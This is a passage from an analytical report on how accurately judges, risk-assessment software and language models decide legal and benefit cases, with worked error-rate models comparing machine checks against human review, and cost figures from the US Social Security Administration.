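M is easy to observe, but A is subject to the selective labels problem, because some people whom the algorithm would have released were in jail. To estimate A, Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. If a judge released everyone below a given score, her cases would give the misconduct rate for that whole group. Many judges came close to this. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, fitted a line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm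 recommended releasing, who were just over 80% of the total. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17% therefore did about three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges did 2.4 points worse, or about 15% more misconduct. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of people. The lottery result follows from the misconduct rates, which were 15.9% among the people the judges released and an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. If both figures are right, the people in jail were on average less risky than those the judges released.

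The 90% figure changes little if misconduct means only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and it is still at least 87% under a more cautious method that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge. The lottery figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half.

The study counts defendants as detained if the judge set money bail and they could not pay it, so some "overrides" reflect the defendant's lack of money more than the judge's view of the risk. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges set money bail more often and did worse with the defendants who were released on it. Part of the gap might therefore close if the court stopped using money bail, even if no judge got better at predicting.

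### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm, apparently not by luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the first half predicted performance in the second. A judge who was one point further behind the algorithm than another in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points further behind in the later half.

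The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts, but they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a new model for each group to imitate its decisions using only the information the original algorithm had. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so whatever else they considered was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that the additional information mostly distracted them.

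The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, for example, which is a poor predictor of risk. After hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they overreacted by detaining more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the better judges did on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money.

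Good reviewers would be hard to pick from their CVs. Experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which judges did well. Police work was the only background that predicted performance, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic study compares judges who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it cannot show whether the advice improved or worsened the judges' decisions. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that directly. The judge received the PSA's scores and a recommendation in a random selection of cases, and decided the rest without them. The choice was between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without depositing money. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim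 data from the trial, covering 1,891 first arrests.

The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody knows how a defendant on cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Random assignment solves much of it. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants. Because they were divided at random, about the same number in each half would behave well on a signature bond. If 600 defendants in the half without scores get a signature bond and behave well, and 620 do so in the half with scores, the judge must have imposed about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bails when given scores. The researchers still can't tell how many unnecessary cash bails there were in either half, but they can estimate the difference, which is what matters for judging the advice.

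They found no significant difference in how often the judge made either kind of error, demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well or releasing someone who then missed court or was arrested.

One reason is that the advice changed few decisions. The table uses counts from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
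|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

Agreement with a machine is poor evidence of its influence, as the left-hand column shows. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and seeing it raised the figure by less than six percentage points. A court that knew only that its judges' decisions matched the software's recommendations three times out of four would greatly overestimate how much the software influenced them.

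*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women, regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. So an average effect near zero can hide changes that matter to particular defendants.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA would have performed without a judge. The trial had no group in which software made the decision, so they could not calculate its error rate exactly. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash, for example, nobody observed the outcome under a signature bond. They instead calculated the highest and lowest error rates consistent with the data. Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail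 than the judge did, whether or not the judge had the scores. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

This result may differ from that of the mid-Atlantic study, in which the algorithm beat nearly every judge, because the two studies covered different tools and courts and used different tests. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants well and still set its threshold in the wrong place. The Wisconsin judge may have been correcting the threshold more than the ranking, which is useful, though a county could also correct it once by changing the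 formula.

### Accepting too much and too little

Reviewers can defer too much to software, which is called automation bias, but they can also dismiss good advice, often because a vivid detail of the case seems more important than the score. A high acceptance rate does not prove automation bias, since a reviewer should accept nearly everything from software that is nearly always right. To tell whether reviewers are deferring too much, an evaluator has to know which outputs were wrong.

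Three numbers then describe the result. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and s the share of its right decisions that they spoil. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × s, where e is the share of cases the software gets wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and s is the share of right decisions they spoil. If the software gets 40% of cases wrong, reviewers who spoil 4% of right decisions need to catch 6% of the errors to break even. If it gets 5% wrong, they need to catch 76%. An agency that improves its software should therefore re-examine its reviewers, because overrides that used to reduce errors may start to add them.

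Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little sign of automation bias among judges. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence on sentences shrank over time. This is reassuring about experienced judges using simple scores, but less so about reviewers, who can let a result stand by doing nothing. Automation bias may also occur mainly when a judge is undecided, and an average over all cases would hide that.

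Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. This let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the underlying prediction. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

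Public pressure can have a similar effect in the other direction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. In both studies, judges seem to have used the recommendation partly to protect themselves from blame. An official who reviews automated fraud findings has a similar incentive if a manager will notice a wrongly cancelled debt but not a wrongly confirmed one.

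According to research on automation bias that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, a reviewer's workload and style of thinking also affect how well they correct a machine. Seeing the machine's answer first has an effect too.

People are most likely to disregard good advice when something else in the file stands out. In a study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, judges were too ready to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious. Judges probably gave the charge too much weight because it is the most prominent fact in the file. The researchers estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These estimates come from simulations that depend on assumptions about how jailed defendants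 would have behaved, but they suggest that ignoring good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice.

### Acceptance rates in Shanghai

Prosecutors in Shanghai use the 206 System to find similar cases and predict sentences, then recommend a sentence to the judge. Wu and Lin report in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that judges accepted 75.8% of the recommendations prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time. The higher acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that the recommendations were more accurate.

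The prosecutors' recommendations may have improved, but the figures would look much the same if they had not. The 206 System learns from past verdicts, so it predicts roughly the sentence that judges have tended to impose. Judges will naturally agree with a prosecutor who recommends that sentence. If Shanghai's judges have been too harsh on some kind of theft for ten years, the software will recommend sentences that are too harsh, and judges will accept them.

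Judges may also be using the same software, because the 206 System recommends sentences to them too. If prosecutors and judges both follow its recommendation, they will agree even when it is wrong. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in simple cases. If judges accept 80% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in difficult ones, with or without AI, the reported gap would appear if 86% of the AI-supported cases were simple, compared with 52% of the others.

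Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives reason to worry about automation bias. Prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the recommended sentence if they saw it first, even when the facts might have justified a different one. Defence lawyers, who have the strongest reason to object, have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. A lower rejection rate may therefore mean either that the recommendations contain fewer errors or that fewer people are able to notice them.

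### Reviewing the work of language models

A risk score gives a reviewer little to check, because the event it predicts has not happened yet. A language model can cite the passage it used. This difference may be why the most encouraging recent experiment involved documents rather than predictions.

When someone in Los Angeles fails to answer a lawsuit over a debt, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. The court first has to check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the company sued in time and can prove that it owns the debt. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys have four minutes per case. The files average about 55 pages, and only 6% of defendants respond, so usually nobody else points out defects.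 The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that the court should have refused judgment altogether in 4% of them, reduced the amount in 10%, and required the company to correct its papers first in 32%.

They then built an assistant that uses language models to check seven requirements. For each one, it recommends an answer and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements where the students would otherwise have had to search through many pages, with the assistant cutting errors by up to 62%.

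The students had more time and resources than court staff. Worledge and colleagues think this makes their estimate conservative, since a hurried attorney has more to gain from help. But a hurried attorney is also less likely to open and read the quotation, so the result may not apply to four-minute reviews. An average gain can also include cases in which a student gave up a right answer because the assistant recommended a wrong one.

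The highlighted quotations were meant to reduce that risk. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research which found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept a model's mistakes, while explanations that help people check the evidence can make them less likely to do so. In another experiment they describe, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries, which readers have to take on trust, improved neither speed nor quality.

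The largest trial with working judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured case resolutions, appeals and writing quality instead. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received the general training alone. At the median level of exposure, districts whose judges received both the assistant and the specific training resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the judgments were, if anything, somewhat better written.

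These results don't suggest that quality suffered, but they are indirect evidence about whether judges catch the assistant's mistakes. A judge who accepts an invented precedent might still produce a well-written judgment that nobody can afford to appeal. The JudgeGPT usage logs are more informative. Judges with specific training used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, where a false answer takes longer to detect. Training can therefore reduce the number of errors judges need to catch, even if they get no better at catching them.

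*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that judges would improve a language model's decisions by reviewing them. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent regardless of sympathy, which was legally irrelevant but influenced the judges. The experiment did not include any review of decisions, but a judge who was influenced by sympathy during a review might overturn a legally correct decision. Some people would want the judge to do that, though it would count as a mistake under the rule-based standard of error.

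### Does human oversight excuse bad software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. These policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research suggests that they mostly cannot. Green argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty or controversial system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official supervising it when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it.

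The evidence from the mid-Atlantic judges strongly supports the claim about ability. They were professionals with a narrow legal objective, a clear report and complete freedom to disagree, and about nine in ten made the results worse. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it concerns what an agency would have done without the promise of human review. Michigan is at least one example of the pattern, since the makers of MiDAS relied on the examiners' nominal role in their defence.

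The best reply to Green is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks, and some of them use it well. The judges who beat the algorithm did so by using facts it had not been given. In Wisconsin, the judge's freedom to depart from the PSA spared defendants unnecessary cash bail they would have faced if the software alone had decided. The law students in the default judgment study did better with software than without it, but the study did not compare them with the software working alone.

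This reply refutes the claim that human review never works, but Green's argument depends only on a weaker claim. A law that requires "a human" to review decisions applies to the nine judges in ten who do harm as well as to the one who helps. An agency that relies on the reply has to show that its own reviewers are like the better judges, and that takes a lot of data. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, and most of their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to show reliably how well a judge had done.

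## Which design leaves fewer errors

Even excellent reviewers can't correct a wrong decision they never see, so the number of errors a design leaves also depends on how often the first decider is wrong and how many of the wrong decisions are reviewed. A worked example with 100,000 cases shows how these quantities combine. Its inputs are illustrative and don't describe a real agency.

### A model of 100,000 cases

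Under the machine check, people decide every case and get 10% wrong. Software flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Reviewers read only the flagged decisions, and they correct 80% of the wrong ones but change 5% of the right ones to wrong ones.

Under human review on request, software decides every case and gets 5% wrong. People challenge 20% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong decisions they see and, again, wrongly change 5% of the right ones. The example assumes a lower correction rate here because a flag points to a particular mistake, whereas a person who complains may say only that the result is wrong.

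| | Machine check | Human review on request |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions that reach a reviewer | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Right decisions that reach a reviewer | 4,500 | 1,900 |
| Total reviews | 10,500 | 2,900 |
| Errors corrected | 4,800 | 400 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 225 | 95 |
| Errors remaining | 5,425 | 4,695 |

Human review on request leaves 730 fewer errors than the machine check because the software starts with 5,000 errors and the human decision-makers start with 10,000. The human review removes only 305 of the software's errors, or 6%, while the machine check removes 4,575 of the human errors, or 46%.

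The same calculation works for any inputs. Let h be the share of cases that people get wrong, d the share of wrong decisions that the software flags, and f the share of right decisions that it flags. As before, c is the share of errors that reviewers correct and s the share of right decisions that they spoil, among the cases they see. After a machine check, the share of cases still wrong is

h(1 − dc) + (1 − h)fs.

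For human review on request, let m be the share of cases that the software gets wrong, a and b the shares of wrong and right decisions that people challenge, and r the share of challenged errors that reviewers correct. The share still wrong is

m(1 − ar) + (1 − m)bs.

Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the software error rate at which the designs break even:

m = [h(1 − dc) + (1 − h)fs − bs] / (1 − ar − bs).

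With the example's inputs, this is 0.05325 / 0.919, or about 5.8%. So software can be more accurate than the people it replaces and still leave the agency with more errors. If it errs in 8% of cases, for example, the agency ends up with 7,452 errors instead of 5,425. If people and software both err in 5% of cases, the machine check leaves about 2,840 errors, compared with 4,695 for human review on request.

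Better reviewing helps the software-first design little unless more people challenge their decisions. If reviewers corrected 80% of the errors that reached them instead of 40%, 4,295 errors would remain. If 60% of the people with wrong decisions also challenged them, 2,695 would remain. The machine check depends more on how well its reviewers correct errors because it sends them so many. The bail studies suggest that 80% may be too high, and if reviewers corrected only half of the flagged errors, 7,225 would remain.

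### When decider and checker make the same mistakes

The assumption that software flags 60% of human errors could also easily be wrong. For example, software that learned from examiners who discount chronic pain won't flag another examiner for doing the same. If software therefore flags only 30% of human errors, reviewers correct 2,400 errors and 7,825 remain. In that case, having software decide first would leave fewer errors as long as it erred in less than about 8.4% of cases.

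An agency can't detect this problem from the software's overall accuracy. In a simple machine check of yes-or-no decisions, the software decides each case itself and flags every human decision it disagrees with. Suppose it errs in 5,000 of the 100,000 cases, and people err in 10,000. If the two sets of errors are independent, the software is wrong in 5% of the cases that people get wrong, which is 500 cases. It flags the other 9,500 human errors, along with 4,500 correct decisions. But if all the software's errors are in cases that people also get wrong, it flags only 5,000 of the human errors. The table assumes the same reviewers as before.

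| Software's error rate | Errors it shares with people | Decisions flagged | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 (independent) | 14,000 | 2,625 |
| 5% | 5,000 (all of them) | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 (all of them) | 8,000 | 3,600 |

The software in the first two rows is equally accurate, but the second row has more than twice as many remaining errors. The software in the third row is much more accurate, but it still leaves more errors than the first because all its mistakes are in cases that humans also get wrong. A checker is useful only where it is right and the first decider is wrong, so its independence matters as much as its accuracy. An independent checker also raises more false flags, which gives reviewers more to read.

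If an agency's best software, which has a 5% error rate, decides first and people review its decisions on request, 4,695 errors remain. If the same software instead checks decisions made by people, fewer errors remain unless those people also get more than about 3,260 of the software's 5,000 wrong cases wrong.

Independence also matters when humans review automated decisions. Reviewers who apply the software's faulty rule, as Michigan's examiners did with the MiDAS logic trees, may correct none of its errors. In the example, they would still wrongly change 95 correct decisions, leaving 5,095 errors, more than with no review.

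### Tests of language models as judges

Realistic values for h and m are hard to find, because measuring them requires knowing the right answer to each case. Researchers have therefore mostly tested language models on simulated cases whose right answers they fixed in advance.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeats an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran on 61 US federal judges. In the experiment's case, a passenger had been badly hurt in a car crash in Kansas or Nebraska, and the judge had to decide which state's law governed her damages. Nebraska law would let her recover $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harms, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The materials placed some judges in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. They placed the others in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with "the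 most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the crash. They wanted to test the prediction that open-ended standards let judges decide in a biased way, for example in favour of plaintiffs, as they explain on the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

The researchers also varied which party deserved more sympathy, making eight versions of the case in all. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same papers, 25 times for each version, and then tried seven other models.

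| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Posner and Saran ran the main experiment in 2025 with GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Memorisation probably doesn't explain GPT-5's perfect score, because when Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it could not identify the original study and sometimes confidently named the wrong scholar.

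Still, 200 correct answers to eight versions of one dispute are weaker evidence than 200 correct answers to different cases. Posner and Saran agree that repeated runs are more like asking one person the same question many times than like asking many people. If a model got 200 unrelated cases right, one could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1.5%. With eight unrelated cases, that limit would be about 31%, and these eight versions are closely related. An agency would need about 50 varied cases, all decided correctly, to show that its software's error rate was below the example's break-even rate of 5.8%.

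The judges' score is also hard to apply to an agency. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and 48 of the 61 had to use South Dakota's vaguer standard. Of those 48, 22 (46%) reached the result that Klerman and Spamann considered correct, compared with 10 of the 13 judges (77%) who used Wyoming's rule.

Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* reports that three of the 31 judges who decided its war-crimes appeal wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the decision they gave. That is a mistake on any view of the law, and GPT-4o made it in none of its 100 runs. The judges' rate of about 10% happens to match the human error rate in the worked example, but three mistakes made under a one-hour time limit are weak evidence for any estimate.

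### Evidence of shared errors

The car-crash experiment also provides some direct evidence that people and language models can make the same mistakes. All 21 of GPT-4o's wrong decisions came in the South Dakota versions in which the crash was in Nebraska and both parties had lived in Kansas. The judges did worst there too, with 17 of 23 reaching the wrong result. More than half of the judges' wrong decisions, and more than half of the model's, contained the same misunderstanding. They concluded that the parties no longer shared a home state because the driver had moved away after the crash, although the legal test is where the parties lived when the crash happened.

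Assuming GPT-4o had as many runs per version as GPT-5, it was wrong in 21 of 50 runs on the facts that misled most judges. If a court had used it to check these judges by flagging every disagreement, it would therefore have missed about a quarter of their errors, more than the tenth that its accuracy of about 90% might suggest.

GPT-4.1 made the opposite mistake. In every run, it applied the law of the state where both parties had lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. It was therefore right on every set of facts that GPT-4o got wrong. As a check on GPT-4o, it would have flagged all 21 errors despite being only 50% accurate, but it would also have flagged about 100 correct answers. OpenAI made both models, so models from the same developer do not always make the same errors. Nobody could have predicted from the two accuracy figures how well one model would check the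 other.

GPT-5 avoided both mistakes. As models improve, they may make fewer of the simple misreadings that people make, but this experiment cannot show whether they will also share fewer of people's prejudices or mistaken assumptions about evidence.

### Harder cases and weaker tests

In the car-crash case, the decider has complete papers and, at least in Wyoming, there is one correct answer. Models have looked much less reliable on questions that divide judges. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win. Some of the models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. These models are old, but inconsistency is useful to measure because doing so requires no answer key. If a model favours one side in 70% of runs and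 the other in 30%, at least 30% of its answers to that question are wrong, whichever side should win.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests language models on such questions, using 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. Some models wrote arguments for each side, and others judged the case. The researchers varied the strength of the advocates but kept the facts and the law the same, so they could measure how far a decision depended on who had argued it. A good judge has to be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the better advocate. The law may not supply a single right answer in cases like these, and then the m in the formula has no definite value.

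Exam results are a poor substitute for such tests. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, point out that a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, in training. Even when the questions are new, an exam measures fitness for legal work only if those who pass can apply the same skills more widely. It is reasonable to assume this of most people, but a model may be able to pass by taking shortcuts that would fail in practice.

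In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning, and the examiners found citations of provisions that did not exist. The models included GPT-4.1, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the examiners also noticed that the most advanced models' decisions could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. A reviewer therefore can't infer from a polished decision that its reasoning is sound.

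Tests that compare a model with real human decisions mark the model down whenever it is right and the human decision was wrong. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), for example, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences.

The example's 5% error rate for software is plausible for a narrow legal question with a settled answer and a complete file. These experiments don't support that rate for a disability claim that depends on conflicting medical evidence or on a hospital record that nobody requested. Badly designed software can do far worse, as MiDAS did when it decided fraud cases alone. An agency has to measure m on its own cases before it can choose between the designs.

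### Is following the law the right yardstick?

The human error rate in the car-crash experiment depends heavily on what counts as an error. By Klerman and Spamann's definition, 29 of the 61 judges (48%) were wrong. But Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allowed only one answer. It tells courts to consider several factors, including where the injury occurred, and Posner and Saran think a judge could sometimes reasonably apply the law of that place.

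If every South Dakota decision was legally permissible, only the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule were wrong, which is 5% of the 61. A middle position would also count the 14 South Dakota judges whose reasons relied on the wrong date for where the parties lived, which gives 28%. The formula for the machine check gives about 2,800 remaining errors in 100,000 cases at an error rate of 5%, and about 24,900 at 48%. Which design leaves fewer errors can therefore depend on which of the 61 decisions are counted as wrong.

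Some of the departures may have been deliberate. The law required the Kansas cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but two of the three judges who departed from Wyoming's rule openly relied on a public-policy exception to avoid the cap. Courts in many states have raised similar objections to such limits, and 14 state supreme courts have struck them down. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, shortly after the judges took part in the experiment. This suggests that the judges' resistance to the cap was not just confusion, though it doesn't make their choice-of-law rulings correct.

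The outlier method compares decisions with what most judges would do, and evaluating a model by that standard can reverse the result. In one version of the war-crimes appeal, precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only 40% of the judges did. Most of the judges were therefore wrong by the rule-based standard, while GPT-4o was wrong in every run by the consensus standard.

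GPT-4o was also poor at predicting the consensus. Posner and Saran asked it how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction. With precedent in favour of upholding it, the model predicted 18 (72%) whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Among the real judges, 40% upheld the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic and 100% when the defendant was unsympathetic. Telling the model to take sympathy into account did not help, as its answer mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn the "official story" of judging from written opinions, in which judges rarely admit that sympathy played a part. A court that wants to find outlier decisions would do better to use records of what its judges decided.

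Posner is wary of treating a model's consistency as a virtue. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He accepts that some close cases could go either way, but would still rather have a person than a language model decide them, so that people can argue about the choice.

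Even for a decision as simple as calling balls and strikes in baseball, it can be unclear what counts as an error. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) reports that human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and that even critics of automated umpires accept that they are more accurate. But when a pitch barely clips the edge of the strike zone, human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect, although the written rule arguably makes it a strike. A machine that follows the written rule will count those calls as errors.

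For courts, Hasday proposes testing whether a machine matches appeal judges' rulings more often than lower-level judges do. This test uses a standard that the legal system already accepts, but it has the same faults as using reversals to measure error.

Following the law is a much better measure of a benefit agency's decisions than of a supreme court's, because a disability examiner has no authority to develop the law and two claimants with the same condition should get the same answer. But an agency's instructions can be unlawful. Software that applied Robodebt's averaging rule perfectly would have scored 100% on a test based on the department's instructions, yet it would have billed people for money they did not owe. The correct answers for any test should therefore come from the statute and the courts, not from the manual used to program the software.

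### Scattered and repeated errors

The totals in the worked example count 5,000 copies of one mistake the same as 5,000 different mistakes. GPT-4.1 and the federal judges had almost the same overall score, 50% and 52%, but their errors were distributed very differently. Under Wyoming's rule, GPT-4.1 was wrong in all 100 runs, while 10 of the 13 judges were right.

Reapplying also doesn't help when a system repeats its errors. If examiners err independently in 10% of cases, someone who reapplies and gets a new examiner has only a 1% chance of a wrong decision both times. If software errs because it mishandles irregular earnings, everyone with irregular earnings may get a wrong decision, and will get it again if they reapply next year and the software hasn't changed. An average error rate of 5% can therefore mean that everyone faces a small risk of error or that one group is almost certain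 to get a wrong decision.

The total number of scattered errors is also easier to predict. If each of 100,000 decisions a year has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there will rarely be fewer than 9,800 or more than 10,200 errors in a year. Software can be almost perfect until someone updates it or the law changes, and then fail in thousands of cases at once. A system that is right for 19 years and wrong about everyone in the twentieth has the same average error rate as one that is wrong in 5% of cases every year.

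Different people sometimes make the same error, though. In the South Dakota versions of the car-crash case, 14 of the 26 judges who reached the wrong result made the same mistake about where the parties lived. In Michigan, staff who decided fraud cases averaged wages as the software had. Bad training or a misleading form can affect hundreds of examiners almost as uniformly as a line of code. A machine check with a specific rule can be most useful for these shared errors, since one test would catch every instance.

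An agency can correct a repeated error everywhere once somebody identifies it. Suppose a single faulty rule causes 4,000 of the 4,695 errors that remain after human review on request. A random sample of 200 decisions would contain about eight of the errors caused by that rule. If the reviewers recognise the common cause, the agency can repair the rule, reopen the affected cases and reduce the total to about 695. A sample of 200 human decisions might reveal 20 unrelated mistakes, which would give a good estimate of the error rate but few clues about where to find the other 9,980.

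Which design leaves fewer errors can therefore depend on how quickly someone notices a pattern and recognises it as wrong. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt knew about the averaging but did not recognise it as the main fault.

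## Cost, delay and who gets a second look

Correcting errors takes staff time, whether the errors are scattered or repeated. Which design is cheaper depends largely on how the cost of a first decision compares with the cost of a review, and the SSA publishes enough figures to estimate both.

### What each step costs

The Social Security Administration's *FY 2027 President's Budget*, published in April 2026, lists the funding for each kind of work and the number of cases the agency expects to complete. The first three rows of the table show the funding divided by the number of cases for the 2026 fiscal year. The last row is based on the agency's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, which shows that the agency spent about $60 million in the 2024 fiscal year reviewing 358,000 decisions in claimants' favour.

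| Step | Average cost per case |
|---|---|
| First decision on a disability claim | $1,790 |
| Reconsideration | $880 |
| Hearing before a judge | $5,440 |
| Review of a favourable state decision | $170 |

Reviewing a finished decision costs less than a tenth as much as making one, presumably because someone else has already put the file together.

In the earlier model of 100,000 cases, the machine check led to 10,500 reviews, and human review on request led to 2,900. At the SSA's prices, an agency with a machine check would pay $179 million for first decisions and just under $2 million for reviews. The check adds about 1% to the bill, plus the cost of the software, and it can't save money because an examiner still decides every case.

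Human review of automated decisions saves money on examiners because software makes the first decision. The software would still need medical records, which someone has to obtain, so suppose it only halves the cost of a first decision. The agency would then pay about $89 million for first decisions and $16 million for reviews, even if every dispute went to a full hearing. It would save roughly $75 million a year, and more if claimants could also appeal after the machine check, as they can at the SSA now.

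A repeated error reduces this saving, because the agency has to reopen cases, repay people and defend lawsuits. But a failure once every ten years would have to cost over $750 million to cancel the saving. Robodebt's settlements came to 587 million Australian dollars, which is less than that, though they were only part of the scheme's cost. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore be inclined to let software decide. Its budget doesn't include the losses of people like the Michigan claimants who went bankrupt.

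The benefits at stake are also much larger than the administrative savings, so a small difference in accuracy matters more here than a large difference in running costs. If a successful disability claim is worth $270,000 over a lifetime, fewer than 300 wrong decisions misdirect as much money as the agency saves in a year.

### Queues for a hearing

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) hearing backlog shows what happens when an agency has too few people to decide cases. The first three rows of the table come from the SSA Office of the Inspector General and the fourth from the 2027 budget. In the April 2026 row, the number of cases comes from Advocator's *Social Security Hearing Updates 2026* (2026), a blog by claimants' representatives, and the average wait for the fiscal year so far comes from the SSA.

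| Date | Cases waiting for a hearing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2010 fiscal year | 705,367 | 426 days |
| End of 2016 fiscal year | 1,122,014 | 543 days |
| January 2019 | 779,069 | 532 days |
| 2025 fiscal year | 281,000 | 285 days |
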